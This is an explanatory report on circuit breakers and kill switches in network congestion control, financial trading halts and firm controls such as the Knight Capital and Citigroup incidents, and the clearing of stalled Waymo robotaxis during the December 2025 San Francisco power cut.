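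The breaker waits before tripping because some congestion is normal. A link that runs close to capacity loses packets from time to time, the senders slow down in response, and the problem usually goes away. A breaker that tripped at the first loss would cut off senders that were about to slow down. This would especially affect long-distance connections, where senders take longer to learn of the loss. Waiting reduces needless stops but allows thirty seconds of heavy loss before the breaker trips.

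Once tripped, the breaker should normally disable all the traffic that contributed to the congestion. If it reduces the traffic instead, it should cut it to a tenth or less, keep measuring, and cut further if it trips again. Fairhurst requires a much more severe reaction than ordinary congestion control because milder remedies have already been tried. The restriction must last at least as long as the period over which the breaker took the measurements that tripped it, and an operator usually has to restore the traffic. The breaker should also log the event and the measurements that triggered it.

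In the document, how a breaker should respond when measurements stop arriving depends on the route the reports take. If they travel along the same path as the traffic, heavy congestion may have caused the loss, so repeated loss of reports should trip the breaker. If they travel by a separate route, that route may have failed while the traffic flows normally, so the breaker should not trip. The operator should log the fault and may need to investigate. A robotaxi company could apply the same test to a lost connection by asking whether losing contact with the car makes it more likely that the car is doing harm.

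Fairhurst also allows people to make the decision. The trigger alerts staff at a network operations centre, who can shed other traffic, add capacity or delay the stop while they work on the fault. Given the delay budget, this suits congestion that other users can tolerate for some minutes.

RFC 8084 is an unusually complete specification, but the 10% and the three measurements are examples, not tested optimum values. It gives no figures for how often such breakers trip needlessly or too late. It also acknowledges that people whose traffic a breaker cuts off may have trouble finding out that it has tripped, or where.

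### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to publish and check, but it doesn't suit every condition equally well. A 12-minute average at the port gate may be ordinary on a Monday morning and alarming at midnight. An adaptive threshold adjusts to circumstances, but if it learns what is normal from past behaviour, it will also treat a problem that grows slowly enough as normal. Axelsson lists this as a weakness of self-learning intrusion detectors, because an attacker can train the detector to accept the attacker's activity as normal.

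A companion standard for internet calls and video shows a way around this. Perkins and Singh (2017), in *Multimedia Congestion Control*, tie the threshold to an outside standard of good behaviour instead of the stream's own history. The sender estimates the rate X, in bytes per second, that an ordinary transfer with congestion control would achieve on the same path:

$$X = \frac{s}{T_r\sqrt{2bp/3}}$$

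Here *s* is the packet size in bytes, *T*ᵣ the round-trip time to the receiver, *p* the share of packets lost, and *b* a constant that the standard recommends setting to 1. The breaker trips if the stream's actual rate exceeds 10X. With 1,200-byte packets and a round trip of 0.1 seconds, the limit is about 12 megabits a second when 1% of packets are lost and 3.7 when 10% are. A video call sending 5 megabits a second could therefore continue at 1% loss but would have to reduce its rate at 10%, perhaps by dropping to sound only. If the breaker trips again, the call must stop.

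Perkins and Singh rejected other signals as triggers. A longer round trip may mean only that the traffic has taken a different route, and irregular arrival times are a useful early warning but too weak to justify a stop. The breaker also ignores streams that send very few packets, because one or two losses would distort the percentage. If no reports arrive for about 15 seconds, the sender should stop, since it cannot tell whether it is causing congestion. The standard cites measurements on home broadband connections in which the simple formula worked well, but a fuller and more sensitive formula worked better in early tests on mobile networks, so even an adaptive threshold may need adjusting for the network where it is used.

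Publishing a threshold lets people plan around it. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) model the magnet effect in markets and find that tying the halt to volatility instead of price weakens the effect. If the limit were 20 trucks per company, a haulage firm could register a second company. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent honest operators from designing their systems to stay within the limit, as Perkins and Singh want developers to do.

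Publishing a threshold does less damage when the threshold measures the harm itself. A sender that keeps packet loss below 10% to avoid tripping a breaker has still limited the loss, whereas Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests but continued to pollute on the road.

A competitor or attacker may also want to cause a stop. Fairhurst warns that someone could inject false reports of heavy packet loss to make the breaker cut off a victim's traffic, so the breaker must check that its measurements are authentic. Complaints from the public are harder to authenticate. A port that received twenty calls about one company's trucks could check the gate camera before holding them, if the delay budget allowed it.

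## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

US stock exchanges have halted trading at published thresholds since 1988, so economists can search decades of price data for signs that traders plan around those thresholds. A market is a shared resource because everyone in it depends on the same buyers and sellers. If one firm's software floods the market with sell orders, it uses up the available buyers and lowers the price for every other seller, including pension funds that have no dealings with the firm.

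### Halting the whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges had no agreed plan for halting trade, but trading broke down in parts of the market anyway. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued that planned, coordinated halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". US exchanges adopted the first such halts a year after the crash.

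Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, gave a theoretical reason for halts. When a very large burst of orders arrives, traders lack the information they need, and prices can move far from the level that would balance supply and demand. Someone willing to buy at $90 may hold back because the order could go through at $95 by the time it reaches the exchange. A well-designed halt gives such buyers time to come forward.

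Exchanges have found it hard to choose the thresholds. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms, describes how each revision responded to problems with the previous rule. The 1988 rule halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12%, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, about 19%. Share prices rose so much over the following years that even the raised limits of 350 and 550 points soon represented quite modest percentage falls.

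On 27 October 1997, the Dow reached the first circuit-breaker limit at 2:36 p.m. after falling only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points, and at 3:30 the second limit closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, considered the halts unnecessary. The Dow had fallen at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of buyers.

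The exchanges then switched to percentages and raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The new rule failed to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% by 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some securities traded at one cent. The fall never reached 10%, and even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. In 2012 the exchanges adopted the present thresholds and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies.

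| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If the market reopens after a 7% halt and stays near that level, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. The late-day exception prevents halts that would leave little or no trading time before the 4 p.m. close. A 15-minute halt at 3:40, for example, would leave only five minutes.

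From 9:30 a.m., a central data system checks the index every second. When the fall reaches a threshold, the system alerts the exchanges, and the exchange that lists each stock, called its primary exchange, orders a halt. Fifteen minutes later, the primary exchange holds a reopening auction, which sets the single price at which the most shares can trade. If buyers want 5,000 shares at $93 and 8,000 at $92, and sellers offer 9,000 at $93 and 8,000 at $92, the auction price is $92.

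### Pausing a single stock

The flash crash also led to the limit up–limit down rule, which stops trades in a single stock at extreme prices. A central system keeps a moving reference price for each stock, roughly the average of its trades over the past five minutes, and sets a band around it. The band is 5% either side for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. Very cheap stocks have wider bands, as do many stocks in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

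If a large company's shares have a reference price of $100, nobody may trade them below $95 or above $105. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, the stock enters a limit state, and buyers have 15 seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price. If they do not, the primary exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds a reopening auction. The 15-second wait prevents a brief gap in demand from pausing trading, much as a breaker on a network path waits for several bad measurements before it trips.

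The rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the open after a slump in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not started trading or were paused, so dealers could not reliably value the funds or hedge their risk. One large S&P 500 fund briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, while the index was down only about 5%.

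The reopening auctions led to repeated pauses. NYSE Arca, which listed most of the affected funds, limited how far a fund's reopening price could be from its last price. If the price that balanced the orders fell outside this limit, called a collar, the auction took place at the edge of the collar and left many orders unfilled. Trading then quickly hit the next price band, and the exchange paused the fund again.

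The exchanges later changed the procedure. If an auction can't balance the orders within the collar, the primary exchange now extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar, and the other exchanges wait. The market-wide halts of March 2020 provided a partial test, because NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX already extended their reopening auctions this way and Nasdaq did not. According to the MWCB Working Group, exchange-traded products with the extension were less likely to be paused again in the half-hour after reopening. The exchanges list different products, so the extension may not explain the whole difference. Nasdaq has since adopted it.

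Trading pauses in individual stocks can disrupt the rest of the market. Moise (2023) found that during the COVID-19 crisis, these pauses interfered with trading and fragmented the market at times of stress.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a year of volatile share prices. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

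The index triggered both halts on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. According to Liu (2023), trading resumed at 13:28 after the first halt, and the index reached the 7% threshold six minutes later. On 7 January the index hit the 5% threshold at 09:42. Trading resumed at 09:57, and the market closed for the day three minutes later, half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after four trading days.

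The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares when trading first reopened knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. That gave them a good reason to sell at once. The US limits of 1997 had a similar flaw, and the MWCB Working Group reports that people believed at the time that it had added to the selling. Today's US thresholds leave six percentage points between the first and second halts, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

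An index-based breaker may also spread selling from one group of shares to another. When some shares fall, the whole market moves closer to a halt, which gives the owners of other shares a reason to sell. Liu divided the six minutes on 4 January into three-second steps and found that one group of shares followed another's price changes three seconds later. That fits the explanation, but six minutes of data is limited evidence, and shares often follow one another down without a breaker.

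### Why expecting a halt can increase volatility

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how a magnet effect can arise in a stock market. The details below come from the 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang.

The model has one stock and two investors. The stock pays a single dividend at the end of the day. Investors watch the expected dividend D change as news arrives:

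$$dD_t = \mu D_t\,dt + \sigma D_t\,dZ_t$$

Here μ is the true growth rate, σ is the volatility and Z is a random process that represents the news. One investor knows the true growth rate. The other believes it is μ + δ, where

$$d\delta_t = -\kappa(\delta_t - \bar{\delta})\,dt + \nu\,dZ_t$$

The same news drives both equations, so this investor becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. The parameter ν sets how strongly the investor reacts, κ sets how quickly the reaction fades, and δ̄ is the long-run average disagreement. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price. With α at 0.07, it closes after a 7% fall.

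Without a breaker, the more optimistic investor borrows money to buy extra stock and sells some of it whenever the price falls, to remain able to repay the loan. Once a breaker closes the market, the optimist can no longer sell, and further bad news could leave the stock worth less than the debt. Both investors have logarithmic preferences, which means they will not accept any chance of losing everything, so the optimist has to pay off the whole debt by the time the market closes. The only possible buyer is the pessimist, who will buy only at a price that reflects pessimistic beliefs.

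Suppose the stock is worth $100 to the optimist and $90 to the pessimist, and the optimist has 90% of the wealth. In an open market, the price is the average of the two values weighted by wealth, about $99. When the market closes, the price has to be $90, however little the pessimist owns, so the breaker adds about $9 to the fall. If the two were equally wealthy, the open-market price would be about $95 and the breaker would add about $5. This is why a breaker increases volatility more when the pessimist has less of the wealth, a result the draft describes as surprising.

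The optimist starts selling before the threshold, in case the market closes, so part of the extra fall comes early. Near the threshold, each piece of bad news moves the price further than it would without a breaker, and the price is more likely to reach the threshold. A regulator who chooses a threshold using prices from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trip. The breaker makes very large daily price swings less likely, but it makes medium-sized ones more common and can raise volatility within the day considerably.

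In their 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues concluded that a breaker reduces welfare because it prevents investors from sharing risk. In the published paper, they find that a halt can raise or lower welfare, depending on how much of the trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation. A halt hurts an investor who needs to reduce a dangerous position, but it can protect one who is about to trade on a mistaken belief. An exchange can't easily tell which kind of trading is causing a fall in prices.

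### The four US halts of March 2020

As COVID-19 spread and the oil price collapsed in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point after reopening | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
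| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time without serious trouble, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. CME, which trades S&P 500 futures, halted them by hand only after hearing about the halt on a conference call, about a minute after the index had fallen 7%. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached their reporting system after the halts began.

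The futures had also hit their own 5% overnight limit before each of the three morning halts, so their price could not fall further to reflect the selling waiting for the stock market to open. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7%. After a 15-minute halt, it now reopens the futures five minutes before the stock market, which gives stock traders a futures price to refer to.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, because volatility fell after each reopening. This is weak evidence, since volatility might have fallen anyway and the exchanges were judging their own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one group with the change in a comparison group, and finds that the halts raised volatility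 just after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that the halts were stabilising on balance.

In an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen said that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts.

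### Did traders rush towards the threshold?

The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. But Chen and his co-authors found that volatility and trading volume in S&P 500 futures rose as the index approached a threshold. Volatility rose faster the closer the index came, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises.

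The Federation's researchers examined trades and quotes for companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and just outside it, around four actual halts. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after a single second, which left little time to observe prices approaching the threshold. Chen and his colleagues used futures data from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. This gave them far more observations and did not require a halt. But volatility usually rises when prices fall, with or without a breaker, so the pattern is consistent with their model but does not prove that the breaker caused it.

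The MWCB Working Group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%, because prices kept falling after the 7% halts and did not settle near either threshold. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching 7%. But the magnet effect is about how fast prices approach a threshold, so further falls after trading reopens do not rule it out.

The magnet effect is probably strongest when the threshold is close and the closure is long. In the model, as at China's second threshold, the market closes for the rest of the day. Traders have much less to fear from a 15-minute halt. China's experience is therefore weak evidence on whether the US should widen its first threshold to 10%. A subcommittee of advisers to the SEC proposed that change in 2016, partly because of what had happened in China.

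### Thresholds that depend on volatility

A fall of a given percentage is more unusual in a calm market than in a turbulent one. The S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day in the first three weeks of February 2020 and by 3.3% a day in the first week of March. A 7% fall was ten times the average daily move in that part of February but about twice the average in that week of March.

Chen recommends setting the threshold according to the market's underlying volatility. China's breaker would then have had a wider band than the American one, but its band was narrower. Lera and colleagues' model also supports triggers based on volatility.

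A threshold tied to volatility could rise during a crash, because crashes raise volatility. If the exchanges had kept the threshold at ten times the average daily move, it would have risen to 33% in March 2020, too high to halt trading even in a repeat of October 1987. Measuring volatility over several years would prevent this, but the threshold would then adjust only slowly to a lasting change in the market. A cap on the threshold would be simpler.

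Chen also suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, since a price can fall quickly just because the news is bad. Exchanges could, for instance, watch for a shortage of buyers or a gap between the prices of futures and the shares behind them. Such a trigger would be more accurate but harder for traders to understand and predict. *Breaking news*, a study of S&P 500 futures, describes a similar trade-off with simple, transparent rules, which are attractive but can keep prices from reflecting news as it arrives and so create bad incentives.

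US and Asian rules were tested again in April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs. The S&P 500 fell 6.0% on 4 April, short of the 7% threshold. On 7 April the Osaka Exchange briefly halted trading in Japanese share futures. South Korea's exchange used a narrower measure called a sidecar, which suspends computer-driven "program" orders for five minutes after a sharp move in futures while other trading continues.

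Taiwan does not let a share fall more than 10% in a day. Trading can continue at the limit, but sellers who can't find a buyer there have to wait. Taiwan's main index lost 9.7% on 7 April, when many large companies fell to their limits, and another 4% the next day. The limit seems to have postponed part of the fall, although new selling may also have contributed to the second day's loss.

Unlike the United States, the European Union has no market-wide circuit breaker, and each trading venue sets its own halts. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Delivers Rules On The Single Volume Cap* (2025) reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published draft standards for these halts in April 2025. According to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, the draft would require venues to have trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms, follow common principles when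 calibrating them, and publish information about them. Venues could still choose different thresholds.

### Cutting off one firm

When one firm's software is at fault, limits at that firm can stop the problem sooner than a market-wide halt, and with less harm to other traders. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to US exchanges to check orders before sending them. Their systems must be designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

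A check before an order leaves the firm needs no human decision, so it can work within even a very short delay budget. But it can only catch errors its designers expected. EU rules therefore also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program and leave the rest running. Trading venues need a kill function too, for when a member can't cancel its own orders or the venue has suspended the member.

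India's market regulator issued rules in February 2025 that give retail trading algorithms identifiers, so that an exchange can use a kill switch on the orders from a particular algorithm.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Suppose a firm has bought $100 million of shares and its software is about to sell futures to offset the risk. A kill switch triggered at that moment leaves the firm holding the shares with no protection against a fall in their price. To reach a safe state, a trading firm therefore usually needs someone to take over its remaining positions and reduce them in an orderly way.

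### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

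Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending small orders to the market long after it had filled the originals.

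The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails to a group of staff. It sent 97 of them, which named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that had a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so staff had to remember it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, it was hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

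Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

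Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had blocked new orders, it would have stopped the router in about a second. A limit that low might have caused needless stops on ordinary days, but the positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. A person had little chance of diagnosing the fault in that time, but a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards could have worked.

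Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Before the rule took effect, the firm had reviewed its controls for compliance and concluded that they were adequate. According to the SEC, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

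### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many more working controls than Knight, and some of them blocked orders. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

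The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial conduct regulator, explains why the trader missed the mistake. The trader checked one field that normally shows the order's total value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. The "hard" blocks, which no trader could override, removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

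In London, Citigroup lacked the most important hard block, a limit on the total value of an order. It limited only the individual items within it, to $2 billion each. Citigroup's New York desk had limited total order value since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the market.

Another $7 billion failed to enter the trading system, leaving $189 billion for an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Its slow pace happened to act as a safeguard, because less than 1% of the value had been sold when the trader cancelled the order. Automatic checks also suspended 242 of the 284 remaining share orders while they were in progress. One check, which suspended sales of a share after its price moved by a set percentage, was less effective than it should have been because Citigroup had raised its threshold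 from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

Staff were supposed to catch what the software missed. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. When share prices fell, the desk called colleagues and read the newswires to find out why, not realising that Citigroup was responsible. A separate monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and large investment firms.

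The trader noticed at 09:07 that the desk's position was wrong, found the mistake, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. The monitoring team emailed its warning at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 European countries in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes after the sales began, less than the 7% that would halt an American market. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures especially serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

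Citigroup changed its controls within two weeks. It lowered the price-movement threshold back to 5% on 6 May, and on 13 May it gave the London desk a $4 billion limit on the total value of an order, nine years after the New York desk got one.

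## Clearing robotaxi fleets from roads and emergency scenes

When a robotaxi's trip ends early, the car is still standing in the road, whereas a cancelled share order leaves nothing behind. The operator has to move the car out of the way, often on streets that are already jammed, and may need help from the police or fire service. During San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025, reports of stalled Waymo cars peaked after the company had suspended its service.

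### The evening of the power cut

A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came when cars requested human confirmation, because they stayed where they were until they received an answer.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, until the requests surged around 5 p.m. The company suspended rides at 5:55, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

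The city's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. The table combines the two filings with a text message quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail |
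| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and tell robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
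| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car fully blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff ask again when a crew will reach the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stalled cars peak |

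Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, about two per car.

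Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic queues, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way. Even so, 1,593 stops of two minutes or more add up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be much higher. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote staff it had for each car. The city cannot look up the duration or location of the stops either, because Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state.

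San Francisco recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The transport agency believes the true number of incidents was well above 42 because its staff were too busy to record them all. It also says it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

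### Why the cars got stuck

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car but becomes a problem when hundreds of cars do it at once.

Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road, each car requests confirmation once in every 30 minutes of driving, and the remote staff can answer 12 requests a minute. The cars send nearly 17 requests a minute, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 360 cars are moving, since they send exactly 12 requests a minute. The other 140 are stopped at intersections, each for nearly 12 minutes. If the company had parked 140 cars at the kerb beforehand, about as many would have kept moving and far fewer would have been in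 the way. These numbers are invented, but in any fleet that sends more requests than its staff can answer, the extra cars take up road space without increasing the number of passengers carried.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. A few days after the outage, Smith speculated that Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning them. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When several cars are lined up, answering the second doesn't help until the first has moved, so staff who handle each request separately can spend their time on cars that have nowhere to go. Smith argued that such gridlock is difficult to undo if the system treats every car as independent.

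Other accounts support him. Mission Local reported groups of up to five stalled Waymos around the city that night. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* quotes Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, who has seen a long line of Waymos stop because the first could not determine what to do. These reports don't prove how Waymo's staff handled the queue, but the company told the March hearing that it had since introduced a triage system for operational problems.

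Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert should help Waymo withdraw cars sooner, but on 20 December it would probably not have gone off until around 5 p.m., when staff were already falling behind. A trigger based on the number of dark signals could have given the company several hours' warning, but Waymo would then have withdrawn cars that, by its account, were still coping.

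A second change lets the company mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the example above, halving the requests would reduce them to about eight a minute, which the staff could handle. But Waymo introduced the confirmations to stop cars from entering intersections when they shouldn't, and with fewer confirmations the cars have to make more of these decisions correctly on their own. The change also depends on a working connection, and Smith pointed out that the cars could not have received any remote help if the power cut had taken down the mobile network.

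### The work that fell to emergency staff

Power cuts already keep emergency services busy. San Francisco's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours instead of its usual 507. Dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. These calls, one of which took 53 minutes, lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and the city believes that staff spent a large majority of that time on hold.

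Every step of moving a driverless car out of a fire crew's way takes somebody away from the emergency. According to SFMTA, the crew first tries to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, the crew talks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's remote worker can't reposition the car, the worker may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

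The delayed ambulance shows that answering the phone faster is not always enough. City staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28, and 27 minutes later they were still trying to find out when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Staff with the authority and training to move the car themselves might have got the ambulance through much sooner. City records show that first responders moved stalled cars in at least four incidents that day, while Waymo told the commission that it knew of two.

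The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers messaged Waymo to avoid certain areas and then called five times, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Texting is a poor way to stop vehicles in an emergency because it depends on two busy people and covers one car at a time.

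A robotaxi can also obstruct an ambulance during a local emergency. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* reports that a Waymo stopped sideways in the middle of a road and temporarily blocked emergency vehicles heading to the scene. A police officer then moved it.

San Francisco had another mass stall on 4 July, when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* adds that tow trucks had to remove several cars whose batteries, according to Waymo, had run out in the heavy traffic. A remote order cannot move a car with a flat battery, so a fleet that waits too long to leave may be unable to.

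Four days later, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US road safety regulator, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare and called these failures a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that cannot handle a situation even when every part works as intended.

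The letter named no company, though Axios took it to be aimed at Waymo in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of the month and reminded them of his enforcement powers, but he set no performance standard or deadline for a fix. In a later speech, published by NHTSA, he said that many developers had responded well and that the response had included a recall.

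### Ordering a fleet out of an area

On 1 July 2026, a week before the letter, California gave its emergency officials a more direct remedy. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, lets them send an "emergency geofencing message" that directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Police officers, dispatchers and first responders may send one, and the statute does not limit the power to them.

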